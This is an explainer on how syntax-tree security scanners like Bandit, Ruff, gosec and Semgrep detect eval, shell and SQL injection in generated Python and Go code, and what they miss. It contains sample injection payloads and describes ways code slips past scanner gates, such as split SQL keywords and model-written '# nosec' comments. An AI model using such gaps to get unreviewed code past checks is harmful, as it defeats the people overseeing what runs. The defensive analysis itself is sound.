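# Syntax-tree scanning for dangerous calls in generated code, and what it misses compared with data-flow analysis

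## Source code, syntax trees and dangerous calls

Static analysis examines a program without running it, and programmers have long used it to look for security flaws. One of its simplest forms searches the program's syntax tree, the structure that a parser builds from source code. The scanner has a list of rules, each describing a pattern in the tree, such as a call to a function named `eval` or a database query built by joining strings, and it reports every match. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, works this way. Data-flow analysis is more laborious. It computes which values can reach which points in a program, and tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep use it to trace a value from where it enters the program to the call where it could do damage.

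Syntax-tree scanning and data-flow analysis are both older than the language models that now write code, and people run the same tools on their output. How much syntax-tree scanning misses depends largely on how a program builds the text it passes to dangerous calls.

### Calls that turn text into instructions

Most functions treat a string as data. For example, `print(name)` displays the string whatever it contains. A few functions instead pass the string to an interpreter that runs it as instructions, so a stranger who wrote part of the string can control part of what runs.

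Python's `eval` is the clearest example, since it runs a string as a Python expression. MITRE's *CWE-95* gives a short script that asks the user for a comma-separated list of numbers, passes the answer to `eval`, and adds up the result. The script works if the user enters `1, 2, 3`, but entering `__import__('subprocess').getoutput('rm -r *')` deletes every file in the current directory. The fix is to split the answer at the commas and convert each piece with `int()`, which raises an error on anything that isn't a whole number.

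In *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf* (May 2024), a user complained that Python's documentation had no warning about `eval` or the related function `exec`, which runs whole statements. The user credited a blog post from the security company Snyk on code injection caused by generative AI. One complaint doesn't show how often models write such calls. A change to the documentation, mirrored at remotebranch.eu, adds a warning to both functions that they execute arbitrary code.

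Shell commands are the second case. A shell is the program that interprets typed commands, and it gives special meaning to characters such as `;` and `$`. In a harmless example from Semgrep's *Command injection prevention for Python*, `subprocess.call('echo $HOME', shell=True)` prints the user's home directory because the shell replaces `$HOME` with its value. The same call with `shell=False` throws an error. Suppose a web page lets visitors test a connection by running `os.system("ping -c 1 " + host)`. If a visitor enters `example.com; rm -r *` as the host, the shell runs `rm -r *` as a second command. According to Python's documentation, as quoted on the Python bug tracker in *Message347255* (aldwinaldwin, 2019), an application that invokes a shell is responsible for quoting such characters.

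The third case, the database query, separates the scanning methods best because programs so often build queries in stages. All three cases have numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weakness types, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Eval injection is CWE-95, CWE-78 covers shell commands, and CWE-89 covers SQL, the language of most database queries. The definitions of CWE-78 and CWE-89 have almost the same wording. Each describes a product that builds a command from input an outsider can influence and fails to neutralize characters that could change the command's meaning. CWE-95 describes a product that fails to neutralize code syntax in its input before using that input in a call such as `eval`. CWE-95 sits beneath CWE-94, the broader category of code injection, so two tools can file the same line under different numbers without either being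 wrong.

### SQL injection on one input

Take a site that looks up users by name. The visitor's text arrives in a variable called `name`, and the program runs this line:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Here `cur` is a cursor, the object through which Python talks to a database. If the visitor types `Alice`, the database receives `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'Alice'` and returns Alice's row. Python's *sqlite3* documentation supplies a less friendly input, `' OR TRUE; --`. Put that in place of `Alice` and the database receives:

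```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR TRUE; --'
```

The visitor's quotation mark closes the one that the programmer opened, so the database compares the name with an empty string. `OR TRUE` then makes the condition hold for every row, so the visitor gets the whole table. The semicolon ends the statement, and the two hyphens comment out the leftover quotation mark, which would otherwise cause a syntax error. The finished string doesn't show which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

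Adding a second condition to the query doesn't necessarily help. In an example from MITRE, the program restricts results to items that the logged-in user owns, and the attacker enters `name' OR 'a'='a` as the item name. SQL groups `AND` before `OR`, so the ownership test applies only to the part before `OR`. The part after it is always true, so the query returns every item.

The damage an injected query can do depends on the database and the function that runs it. An attacker might enter `'; DELETE FROM users; --`, which turns one statement into two. The `execute` method in Python's `sqlite3` module accepts a single statement and raises an error on more, but `executescript` runs any number. Microsoft SQL Server has a built-in function that runs shell commands, so there, as MITRE points out, an injected query can become an injected shell command. A customer named O'Reilly can also break the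 query by accident, because the apostrophe in the name acts as a quotation mark.

The standard remedy is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the text of the query and the values separately:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The text of the query is now fixed, so the database looks for a user whose name is literally `' OR TRUE; --` and presumably finds none. Placeholders can stand only for values, so a program that lets the visitor choose which table or column to search has to check that choice against a list of permitted names instead.

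### From text to tree

To a text search, the vulnerable line above is a row of characters. Python's parser turns it into a tree of nodes, and Python's *ast* documentation (the letters stand for abstract syntax tree) defines each kind. The tree for the line looks like this, with one minor field left out, which marks whether the code reads a variable or assigns to it:

```
Expr(
  value=Call(
    func=Attribute(
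      value=Name(id='cur'),
      attr='execute'),
    args=[
      BinOp(
        left=BinOp(
          left=Constant(value="SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '"),
          op=Add(),
          right=Name(id='name')),
        op=Add(),
        right=Constant(value="'"))]))
```

`Expr` wraps an expression that stands alone as a statement. It contains a `Call`, which has a function and a list of arguments. The function is an `Attribute` node for the `execute` attribute of `cur`. The single argument is a `BinOp`, an operation on two operands, and its left operand is another `BinOp` because Python adds from left to right. The branches end in `Constant` nodes, which hold text the programmer typed, and a `Name` node for the variable.

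The tree leaves out spacing and comments. If the programmer had spread the call over five lines, the nodes would be the same except for the line and column numbers Python attaches to them, which a scanner uses to locate the call in the source. A rule can now match any `Call` whose function has the attribute `execute` and whose first argument is a `BinOp`, as is the case here.

`Name(id='name')`, by contrast, holds only a variable's name. The node is the same whether the value came from an outside user or from the programmer. To find out which, one has to look elsewhere in the tree for the statements that assigned the value, which appear as `Assign` nodes (`q = ...`) or `AugAssign` nodes (`q += ...`).

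### Six programs

Six short programs show where the methods differ. In each, `name` comes from a web request. In Flask, a common Python web framework, this is written `request.args["name"]`.

Program 1 concatenates the query inside the call.

```python
name = request.args["name"]
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Program 2 does the same concatenation in one expression, but stores the result in `q` first.

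```python
name = request.args["name"]
q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cur.execute(q)
```

Program 3 starts `q` as a constant and extends it in later statements.

```python
name = request.args["name"]
q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '"
q += name
q += "'"
cur.execute(q)
```

Program 4 builds the string as program 3 does, inside a helper function in another file.

```python
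# queries.py
def by_name(name):
    q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '"
    q += name
    q += "'"
    return q

# app.py
from queries import by_name
name = request.args["name"]
q = by_name(name)
cur.execute(q)
```

Program 5 reads `name`, perhaps to greet the visitor, but keeps it out of the query.

```python
name = request.args["name"]
q = "SELECT * FROM users"
cur.execute(q)
```

Program 6 uses a parameterized query.

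```python
name = request.args["name"]
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Programs 1 to 4 send the database the same string when given the same visitor input, and entering `' OR TRUE; --` returns every row of the table to the visitor's browser in all four. Programs 5 and 6 are harmless. Programs 1 and 2 are textbook SQL injection, and code similar to both appears among the examples for *B608*, Bandit's rule for that flaw. Programs 3 and 4 use multi-step construction, where the code assembles a value over several statements or functions before the call.

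Programs 2, 3, 4 and 5 all end in `cur.execute(q)`. That line has the same syntax tree in each program, a `Call` whose only argument is `Name(id='q')`. Three of the four programs are open to attack, but nobody could tell from the line alone which one is safe.

### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program. In all six programs it is `request.args["name"]`. A sink is a call that is dangerous if untrusted data reaches it. Here the sink is `cur.execute`, and specifically its first argument. Program 6 passes `name` as the second argument, which the database treats as a value. A tool that counts the whole call as the sink will wrongly report program 6.

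A sanitizer is an operation that makes untrusted data safe for a particular sink, but not necessarily for others. Python's `shlex.quote()` escapes a string for the shell, whose quoting rules differ from SQL's. Doubling every quotation mark in `name` would be enough for programs 1 to 4, because they put the value between quotation marks. It wouldn't protect a query that ends in `WHERE id = ` followed by an unquoted number, because an attacker could supply `0 OR TRUE`, which contains no quotation marks. MITRE's entry lists unquoted fields as a loophole. MITRE calls proper escaping and quoting the most effective defense in one passage, but warns in another that escaping by hand won't make an application secure. The first passage probably refers to tested library functions, and the second to code that the programmer improvised. A scanner that accounts for sanitizers needs someone to list which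 operations work for which sinks.

In these terms, the flaw in programs 1 to 4 is a path from a source to a sink with no sanitizer on it. MITRE similarly describes automated static analysis as a search for patterns that connect sources with sinks in a model of the program's data flow. In its entry, MITRE rates the method's effectiveness as high, without giving figures, and also says that the method finds "some instances".

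Precision and recall supply the figures. Precision is the share of a scanner's reports that are right, and recall is the share of real flaws that it reports:

precision = correct reports ÷ all reports

recall = correct reports ÷ all real flaws

A scanner that reports every call to `execute` makes six reports on the six programs. Four are right, so its precision is 4/6, or 67%, and its recall is 4/4, or 100%. A scanner that reports only queries concatenated inside the call finds only program 1, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%.

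The six hand-picked programs make the first scanner look better than it is, because two thirds of them are flawed. In a code base with a thousand calls to `execute`, four of them flawed, it would still have perfect recall, but its precision would fall to 0.4%. Calculating recall requires knowing every real flaw, including those that no tool reported, and nobody has that list for ordinary code. Published recall figures are therefore based on sets of programs where someone planted the flaws or searched for them by other means.

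### Why people scan generated code

One purpose is to measure a model. Researchers give it a set of programming tasks, scan the answers, and publish the share with a flaw, so the scanner's errors become errors in the result. If one model tends to write program 3 where another writes program 1, a scanner that flags only program 1 will make the first model look safer, although the two programs are equally open to attack.

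Another purpose is to screen code before it is merged into the main copy of a project. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a developer's time, and a developer who sees enough of them will start to ignore the tool. A missed flaw is serious, but a reviewer or a later test may still catch it.

The last purpose is to decide whether code may run at all. Some systems write a program and execute it immediately, without a person reading it, and a scanner can act as a gate between the two steps. If the scanner misses a dangerous call, the call runs. In the six programs, the threat is a malicious visitor exploiting code that was not written to do harm, but a gate may also have to stop code that is itself harmful, such as `os.system("rm -r *")`. That line has a sink but no source, so a rule that looks for calls to `os.system` reports it, while an analysis that reports only paths from untrusted input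 does not.

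## How syntax-tree scanners find dangerous calls and built queries

Bandit finds calls to `os.system` by the function's name. It finds queries built from strings by looking for text that looks like SQL, and it reports that text whether or not the program ever sends it to a database. So it catches some queries that a program builds well before the database call, but it also reports some that nobody could attack.

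Bandit's code is public, so anyone can read its rules and work out what it will report for a given program. The tool began at OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing project, and is now maintained by the Python Code Quality Authority (PyCQA), a group that looks after several Python tools. According to PyCQA's *Bandit*, the tool builds a syntax tree for each file, runs its checks against the nodes, and writes a report at the end.

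### From a function's name to a report

Bandit's code for walking the tree is in PyCQA's *node_visitor.py*. This code parses the file, visits the nodes from the top down, and links each node to its parent, a link that Python's own trees lack. Bandit runs each check only on certain kinds of node, such as calls, imports or strings.

Names need some work first, because a programmer can import a function under another name:

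```python
import subprocess as sp
from os import system

sp.call("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
system("ping -c 1 " + host)
```

When Bandit visits the import statements, it records that `sp` stands for `subprocess` and `system` for `os.system`. At the two calls, it looks up these names to get `subprocess.call` and `os.system`, the full names its rules use.

However, the record is only a table of names, so if the programmer later defines a function called `system` in the same file, Bandit still treats a call to it as `os.system`. One of the developers wrote in a comment at that point in Bandit's code that it needs better tracking of names. Some calls have no fixed name to look up. For example, `foo.mylist[0](a, b)` calls whatever function is first in a list, and the helper code in an older copy of Bandit at OpenStack returns an empty string for it.

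Bandit then compares the full name with a list of dangerous functions, which includes `eval`. Each entry can carry a severity, which estimates how much harm the call could do. If an entry has none, PyCQA's *blacklisting.py* uses medium. Each report also has a confidence rating, which is always high for this check and means only that the call is almost certainly there. The check doesn't look at what the program passes to the function, so `eval("2 + 2")` gets the same report as `eval(input())`.

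The same list covers imports of risky modules, including those made by calling `__import__`. If the argument is a string written in the code, Bandit reads the module's name from it. If the argument is a variable, Bandit names the module `UNKNOWN`. According to another comment, resolving the variable would take a symbol table, which is a record of what each name refers to.

For many functions, the check has to inspect the arguments as well as the name. A Bandit check that Snyk reproduces looks for commands that a program runs with administrator rights. If the function is on a configured list and the call contains `run_as_root=True`, the check reports an issue with low severity and medium confidence. A check for `shell=True` needs the same two tests. These tests work because programmers nearly always type `True` directly into the call. If a program stores `True` in a variable first, the call's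 part of the tree contains only the variable's name.

A user can set a minimum for each rating, and Bandit's *manager.py* drops every report that falls below either one. The choice matters a good deal for SQL queries.

### The SQL rule, step by step

A list of dangerous names wouldn't help much with SQL injection, since most calls to `execute` are harmless. Rule B608 therefore looks for the dangerous way of writing a query. PyCQA's *injection_sql.py*, an older copy of the rule, is 119 lines long including its documentation, and the changes up to December 2023 extended the rule without altering its basic procedure:

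1. Start at a string that the programmer typed. Bandit ignores strings that stand alone as a statement, since those are usually documentation.
2. Look at the string's parent in the tree. Go on only if the parent is an operation such as `+` or `%`, a `.format` or `.replace` call on the string, or an f-string. (An f-string has an `f` before the opening quotation mark, and Python fills in the expressions that it contains in braces.)
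3. Rebuild the text of the query from the typed strings, leaving out the variables.
4. Test the text with a regular expression, a pattern for searching text.
5. If it matches, report medium severity and low confidence. Raise the confidence to medium if the whole expression sits directly inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`.

The regular expression accepts text that matches any one of these four lines:

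```
select\s.*from\s
delete\s+from\s
insert\s+into\s.*values\s
update\s.*set\s
```

Here `\s` stands for a space, tab or line break, and `.*` for any text. The match is case-insensitive. Since release 1.9.3 the rule has also matched `VALUES(` with no space before the parenthesis, which is how many people write it.

Step 3 handles queries such as `"SELECT " + val + " FROM " + tab`. Neither string literal matches the regular expression on its own, but Bandit joins them into `SELECT   FROM `, which does. Queries built with `.format` or `.replace` need no joining because the template is already a single string.

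The developers added `.replace` last. Programmers can use it to replace a marker such as `[VALUE]` in a query with a visitor's input, which is as dangerous as concatenation. But `.replace` also has many harmless uses, so Bandit's *Flag str.replace as possible sql injection* (2023) keeps the confidence low, even inside `execute`.

### Bandit on the six programs

In program 1, the parent of the string `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '"` is the `BinOp` node for the first `+`. Bandit climbs to the top of the chain of additions and collects the string literals along the way. The collected text matches the first line of the regular expression. The node above the chain is the call to `cur.execute`, so Bandit reports the query with medium confidence.

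Program 2 contains the same chain, and the scanner handles it the same way until the last step. There, the node above the chain is `Assign`, for the assignment to `q`, so the confidence stays low.

Bandit reports nothing for program 3. The SQL text is the whole right-hand side of `q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '"`, so its parent is the assignment. Assignments aren't on the list in step 2, so Bandit never tests the text. The string in `q += "'"` isn't tested either, because its parent is an `AugAssign` node, which also isn't on the list. The other two statements, `q += name` and `cur.execute(q)`, contain no string literals.

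| Program | Parent of the SQL text | Report from B608 | Open to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+`, inside `execute` | medium confidence | yes |
| 2 | `+`, inside an assignment | low confidence | yes |
| 3 | an assignment | none | yes |
| 4 | an assignment, in another file | none | yes |
| 5 | an assignment | none | no |
| 6 | the call to `execute` | none | no |

Both reports are correct, so Bandit's precision on the six programs is 100%. Its recall is 50%, which falls to 25% if the user sets the minimum confidence to medium, because Bandit then no longer reports program 2.

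The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, tests Bandit on almost the same pair in its Python coding guide. According to the guide's page on MITRE's CWE-89, Bandit 1.7.3 detects a query assigned in one statement but misses the same query when a second statement adds the student's name with `+=`.

The guide's longer example contains a worse miss. Its class for school records has one method that looks up a student and another that adds one. The lookup method builds its query in a single expression, but the add method stores the query template in a variable, `add_values`, and calls `add_values.format(name=name)` further down. The string literal's parent in the syntax tree is then an assignment, and `.format` is called on a variable, so B608 doesn't match. Bandit's output in the guide flags only the lookup method. The guide's attacker exploits the add method, which passes the query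 to `executescript`, and deletes the whole table of students.

### Where the line falls

Bandit can flag a query that a program builds before the call, as program 2 shows, although people often say that scanners of this kind miss all such queries. B608 requires the SQL text and the string operation to be in the same expression. It doesn't need to find the call, so the program can use the result anywhere.

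Suppose the helper in program 4 consisted of one line:

```python
def by_name(name):
    return "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

Bandit would report it with low confidence, although the call to `execute` is in another file that Bandit reads separately.

In the GitHub thread *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user reports that Bandit flagged a function that put a contract name into an f-string query, but CodeQL didn't. A reply explained that CodeQL counts a query as vulnerable only if user-controlled data gets into the string and the string reaches code that runs it. The replier guessed that Bandit flags anything that looks like SQL injection, and so finds more but is probably wrong more often. Nobody in the thread established whether an outsider could choose the contract name, so it isn't clear which tool was right. But a developer who had run only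 CodeQL would have had no warning to check the function.

A query can also get past B608 when a program builds it in one expression, directly inside the call:

```python
cur.execute("".join(["SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '", name, "'"]))
cur.execute(BASE + " WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

On the first line, the parent of the SQL text is a list, which step 2 doesn't cover. If `BASE` holds `SELECT * FROM users`, Bandit also misses the query on the second line. It collects only string literals, so the text it rebuilds begins at `WHERE` and matches nothing. Both lines are as vulnerable as program 1. The rule also has no pattern for `DROP TABLE` or `ALTER TABLE`, so it ignores those statements however a program builds them.

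*Extra spaces added by bandit.code.utils.concat_string* (alistairwatts, 2023) describes a smaller problem. Bandit puts a space between the strings it joins, so if a program splits a keyword in two, as in `'SEL' + 'ECT * FROM table1 WHERE %s' % (param, )`, the rebuilt text starts with `SEL ECT` and doesn't match Bandit's SQL pattern. The user who reported this called the example contrived, and a programmer with nothing to hide would be unlikely to write it. The problem matters more when Bandit is used to block harmful code, because whoever wrote that code may have split the keyword on purpose.

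Two studies that run Bandit on identical code can also get different numbers of flaws if they use different releases. Until a change in February 2023, Bandit tested each piece of an f-string separately. For `f"SELECT {column_name} FROM foo WHERE id = 1"`, it tested `SELECT ` and then ` FROM foo WHERE id = 1`, and neither matched its SQL pattern. The problem never affected f-strings with the variable at the end, such as `f"SELECT * FROM foo WHERE id = {x}"`, because `SELECT` and `FROM` are in the same piece. *Improve detecting SQL injections in f-strings* (kfrydel, 2022) described the problem and supplied a fix, after which Bandit began to test the whole string.

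### The price in false alarms

B608 checks the literal text of a string and ignores the values the program inserts into it. Bandit therefore reports `"SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + str(int(x))`, even though the call to `int` makes it safe. The rule's regular expression also matches ordinary English, so `print("Select a file from " + folder)` produces a warning of possible SQL injection.

Scanners report some queries that contain no variables. Lightrun's *SQL Injection flagged when concatenating strings* reposts a 2021 complaint about an example program that splits a long query over several lines and joins the pieces with `+`. Every piece is a fixed string, and the program passes the values to the database separately, as it should, but Bandit 1.7.0 still reported the query. Another user found that the reports began with release 1.6.3. As of December 2023, the rule still did not check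 whether any part of the expression was a variable.

The programmer can avoid that alarm by deleting the plus signs. Python's parser merges adjacent string literals into one, so the tree contains a single `Constant` and no `BinOp`. The program behaves the same, but Bandit no longer reports it.

Warnings about table names are harder to avoid, because placeholders don't work for table names and B608 can't account for a check against a list of permitted names. The function in the CodeQL exchange, for example, picks its table name from two strings that the programmer typed a few lines earlier. Bandit would still report the query if that table name were the only thing the function inserted.

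Developers suppress such alarms by adding the comment `# nosec`, which makes Bandit skip the line. This was awkward for multi-line queries because Bandit looked for the comment on the first line of the string, where it would become part of the query. *Improve handling nosec for multi-line strings* (kfrydel, 2022) changed Bandit to search every line of the expression. Its example is an f-string containing `SELECT * FROM {table}`.

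A `# nosec` comment is convenient when a person has looked at the query and found it safe. In generated code it may mean nothing, since a model can write it as easily as any other comment. Bandit has a setting that ignores these comments, and anyone who uses the tool as a gate should turn it on.

### Ruff

Other scanners flag somewhat different code. Ruff is a linter, a program that checks source code for likely mistakes. Its maker, Astral, copied many of Bandit's rules into it, including B608, which Ruff numbers S608. According to Astral's *Implement bandit's 'hardcoded-sql-expressions' S608*, the first version inspected strings built with `+`, `%`, `.format` and f-strings, and took its expressions from Bandit's file.

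Astral's *hardcoded-sql-expression (S608)* gives as its example of bad code a `DELETE` query assigned to a variable, with no database call. So Ruff should report program 2 as well as program 1, and miss programs 3 and 4 for the same reason as Bandit. Ruff's reports have no confidence ratings, so a user can't filter out the report on program 2 while keeping the one on program 1.

Python uses `+` to join both strings and lists, and the syntax tree represents both operations with the same node. As a result, Ruff reported some joined lists as SQL injection until August 2024, when *Avoid false-positives for list concatenations in SQL construction* (charliermarsh, 2024) corrected the error.

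### gosec

For programs in the language Go, gosec works from the call backwards. The rules in securego's *sql.go* start at a call to `Query`, `QueryRow` or one of their variants on a database connection or transaction, and then look at the argument that contains the query. Go programmers usually build strings either with `+` or with `fmt.Sprintf`, which fills in a template, and gosec has a separate rule for each:

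```go
// Reported
rows, err := db.Query("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

// Not reported
q := "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
rows, err := db.Query(q)

// Reported
q := fmt.Sprintf("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'", name)
rows, err := db.Query(q)
```

The rule for `+` examines only what is inside the call. It stops at a bare variable, so gosec misses the Go equivalent of program 2, which Bandit catches in Python. The rule for `fmt.Sprintf` also finds the statement that declared `q` and checks whether that statement filled in an SQL template.

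One step misses program 3, because the declaration there holds only a constant and the rule doesn't check later statements that extend it. In this version of the code, the `fmt.Sprintf` rule also requires a variable inside the query call, so it doesn't report `db.Query(fmt.Sprintf(...))` written on one line, the most obvious form of the flaw. Newer releases may have closed this gap.

gosec is more careful than Bandit about harmless queries. Its rule for `+` skips typed strings and named constants, and looks for the definition of a constant in other files of the same package if necessary. The complaint about joined constant strings therefore wouldn't arise. The rule for `fmt.Sprintf` passes a template that inserts only numbers, since a number can't contain a quotation mark. It also passes a template if every inserted value is a constant or has gone through `QuoteIdentifier`, a function in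 a PostgreSQL library that quotes table and column names. This gives gosec a short list of sanitizers. Its reports have high confidence, and by its design they ought to be right more often than Bandit's.

### Semgrep's search patterns

Bandit's developers write each rule as a small Python program. Semgrep's users write a pattern that looks like the code they want to find. In a pattern, a name such as `$QUERY` stands for any expression, three dots stand for any number of arguments or statements, and `"..."` stands for any fixed string. Here is a simple rule for SQL queries:

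```yaml
patterns:
  - pattern: $CUR.execute($QUERY, ...)
  - pattern-not: $CUR.execute("...", ...)
```

The first pattern matches every call to a method named `execute` with at least one argument. The second removes the calls whose first argument is a fixed string, leaving only the queries that aren't fixed.

By shape alone, this rule would report programs 1 to 5, including program 5 because it passes a variable, `q`, instead of a fixed string. But Semgrep also performs constant propagation, working out which variables hold a known constant at a given point. In program 5, `q` holds `SELECT * FROM users` at the call, so Semgrep treats it as a fixed string and drops the report. In program 3, `q` starts as a constant but stops being one at `q += name`. In program 4, `q` comes from a function whose result Semgrep can't determine, at least when the analysis stays within one function. The rule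 should therefore report programs 1 to 4 and pass 5 and 6, which is correct for all six.

The rule catches programs 3 and 4 because it reports every query that it can't show to be constant. It would still report program 4 if `by_name` ignored its argument and returned a fixed query. It would also report every query with a checked table name, and any function that receives a query and passes it on, which is common in larger programs. On a big code base, the rule could easily produce more false alarms than B608, depending on how the programmers organized their database code.

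Semgrep's search mode does more than match the shape of the tree, because it uses constant propagation, a simple form of data-flow analysis. It can determine that a value is constant, but it doesn't trace where a non-constant value came from. Semgrep has a separate taint mode for that, which follows values from sources to sinks.

### Code that doesn't parse

Bandit's rules run on a syntax tree, which Python's parser builds only if the whole file is valid. Generated code is sometimes invalid because the model reached its length limit in the middle of a function, or because someone forgot to remove the model's explanation from around the program. When parsing fails, Bandit skips the file and gives the reason as "syntax error while parsing AST from file", so a missing parenthesis on the last line is enough to keep it from reporting a call to `eval` on the first line.

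Bandit lists skipped files in its report but finds no issues in them. A study that counts only issues will therefore treat broken answers as secure, and a model that writes more broken code will look safer. Issue counts per line of code will also be too low with the older version of *manager.py*, which counts a file's lines before trying to parse them, so skipped files add lines but no issues. It is safer to report unparsable answers separately.

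For a gate, a skipped file is usually harmless because Python can't run it either. This isn't true if Bandit and the program run under different versions of Python. Bandit uses the parser of the Python version it runs under, which is why PyCQA advises users to run it under the same version as their project. For example, Python 3.12 introduced the `type` statement. If Bandit runs under Python 3.11, it will skip a file that contains one, but Python 3.12 will run the file. A gate should therefore reject any file that Bandit skips.

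Researchers can repair incomplete generated code by hand before scanning it, but this takes time and may change the code they meant to measure. They can also search the text directly instead of building a syntax tree. DeVAIC, a scanner for generated Python, uses regular expressions partly so that it can scan incomplete code.

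## What a syntax-tree rule cannot be misled by, and what it cannot see

A text search can handle incomplete code, but its result depends on how the programmer typed the call. A syntax-tree rule takes only the parsed tree as input, so even a badly written rule gives the same result for two files that parse to the same tree.

Most rules check only a small part of the syntax tree at a time. If that part is the same in a dangerous program and a harmless one, the rule gives the same result for both.

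### Layout, comments and quotation marks

These two calls differ in layout and quotation marks, and one has a comment:

```python
os.system("ping -c 1 " + host)

os.system(
    'ping -c 1 '    # one packet is enough
    + host
)
```

Python's parser gives both the same tree, apart from the line and column numbers. A rule that looks for the call will report both or neither. The parser also drops extra parentheses, so `os.system((cmd))` has the same tree as `os.system(cmd)`.

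The table compares a search for the text `os.system(` with a rule that looks for calls to the function `os.system`.

| Code | Text search | Syntax-tree rule |
|---|---|---|
| `os.system("ping -c 1 " + host)` | finds it | finds it |
| `os.system ("ping -c 1 " + host)` | misses it | finds it |
| `# never use os.system(cmd) here` | false alarm | no report |
| `print("os.system() is risky")` | false alarm | no report |
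| `from os import system`, then `system("ping -c 1 " + host)` | misses it | finds it only if the scanner tracks imports |

A better search pattern could allow for the extra space. Separating calls from comments and strings is harder, because the search would have to find where each comment and string begins and ends, which is part of a parser's job. Many search tools also read one line at a time, so they can't match a query that starts on one line and continues with `+ name` on the next.

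In the last row of the table, importing the function directly changes the call's tree. `os.system` is an `Attribute` node, while `system` is `Name(id='system')`, so the same-tree argument doesn't apply here. Bandit finds the call only because it tracks imports.

Some rules also depend on variable names. Brown's *py-find-injection* describes a small scanner that checks the arguments of `cursor.execute` and `session.execute` for string building. Brown calls it "not at all comprehensive, but better than nothing". If the scanner matches only those exact names, it will miss all six example programs, which name the cursor `cur`.

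Comments can also affect a scanner's report, but only if its developers arrange for it. In PyCQA's Bandit, the code that walks the tree also receives a separate list of the `# nosec` lines, so the report depends on both.

### Rules that search the text inside the tree

Python's parser discards the layout around a string but keeps every character inside it. Rule B608 tests those characters with a regular expression, so the wording of the SQL affects whether the rule flags it.

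PyCQA did allow for line breaks inside a query, by setting an option that lets `.*` run across them. Other harmless variations still get in the way. SQLite, for example, accepts `INSERT OR REPLACE INTO`, which overwrites an existing row where a plain `INSERT` would fail. B608's pattern requires `INTO` to come straight after `INSERT`:

```python
"INSERT INTO users VALUES ('" + name + "')"             # reported
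"INSERT OR REPLACE INTO users VALUES ('" + name + "')"  # not reported
```

Both lines are equally open to attack. Ruff's version of the rule has the same kind of weakness because it looks for strings that "resemble SQL statements", in Astral's words.

Before B608 can test a query, it has to rebuild the text from the pieces in the tree. Both of the Bandit defects described earlier arose in that step. The f-string defect meant that two ways of writing the same query got different verdicts:

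```python
"SELECT " + column_name + " FROM foo WHERE id = 1"   # reported
f"SELECT {column_name} FROM foo WHERE id = 1"        # not reported until 2023
```

The defect also affected `INSERT` and `UPDATE` queries with a variable table name in the middle, such as `f"UPDATE {table_name} SET id = 1"`. The first fix kfrydel proposed used a function added in Python 3.9, so Bandit would still have missed these queries under older versions. A reviewer pointed to another program that did without the function, and kfrydel rewrote the fix to work on every version. When the reviewer asked about multi-line strings, kfrydel replied that Bandit's tests seemed to contain no multi-line SQL, and added some.

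The other defect was the space that Bandit puts between joined strings. alistairwatts noticed it while looking for a way to analyze other kinds of data in strings. A maintainer replied that the joining function was for internal use and asked how the problem affected the SQL rule. The proposed repair was to delete the space, but then the rule would miss some queries. In `"SELECT" + columns + "FROM users"`, where `columns` holds `" * "`, Bandit leaves out the variable, so without the added space the rebuilt text would start with `SELECTFROM`, which doesn't match. A more thorough repair would add a space only where Bandit had left out a variable.

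### Why programs 3 and 5 get the same verdict

Programs 3 and 5 both end in `cur.execute(q)`, but only program 3 has put the visitor's text into `q`. No rule that examines only the call can be right about both:

1. The call has the same tree in both programs.
2. The rule therefore reports both calls or neither.
3. Program 3 is open to attack and program 5 isn't.
4. If the rule reports both, it raises a false alarm on program 5. If it reports neither, it misses program 3.

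A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because the information isn't in the call.

B608 gets around this version of the proof because it starts from the SQL text instead of the call. The SQL text isn't the same in the two programs, so a rule of that kind could in principle treat them differently. A slightly longer argument covers B608 as well. Consider another harmless program:

```python
name = "Alice"
q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '"
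q += name
q += "'"
cur.execute(q)
```

Its last four lines are the same as the last four lines of program 3. The remaining line of program 3, `name = request.args["name"]`, also appears in program 5. So every statement in program 3 also appears in a harmless program. A rule that checks one statement at a time therefore can't report anything in program 3 without raising a false alarm on at least one of the two harmless programs. B608 reports none of the three programs.

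The limit comes from how people write the rules. The tree of program 3 contains all five statements, and anyone who reads them together can see the flaw. An early Bandit README describes a check as a function that receives information about "the current element being examined", with the raw node available for more advanced uses. Bandit now also links each node to its parent, so a check could follow these links to the top of the file and examine everything in it.

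### The cost of looking further

Suppose a rule finds `cur.execute(q)` and then searches the rest of the function for any statement that adds something other than a typed string to `q`. It would report program 3 and pass program 5. It would also report the harmless program with `name = "Alice"`, and this one:

```python
q = "Results for "
q += name
print(q)
q = "SELECT * FROM users"
cur.execute(q)
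```

Here the programmer used `q` for a message and then reused it for a fixed query. To accept this program as safe, the rule has to detect that the fourth line replaced the old value before the call. If the fourth line were inside an `if` statement, the rule would have to account for both the case where it runs and the case where it doesn't, which is data-flow analysis.

Looking back a fixed number of lines is an easier way to widen the search, but it can miss an assignment further up in a longer function, and it misses the one in program 4, which is in another file.

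The rule could also report every query that isn't a string literal, as the Semgrep pattern would without constant propagation. On the six programs, its precision would be 80% and its recall 100%. Its precision would be lower on ordinary code. If 200 of a code base's 1,000 calls to `execute` pass something other than a literal, and four of those 200 are flawed, precision falls to 2%.

Even B608, which is much narrower, irritates people who have written most of a query safely. In *not distinguishing sql statement with mixed stringbased query construction and sanitised parameterised*, pindge complained that Bandit 1.8.6 reported a `DELETE` query that used a placeholder for its value. The query also inserted a table name through an f-string, and B608 can't trace where that name came from.

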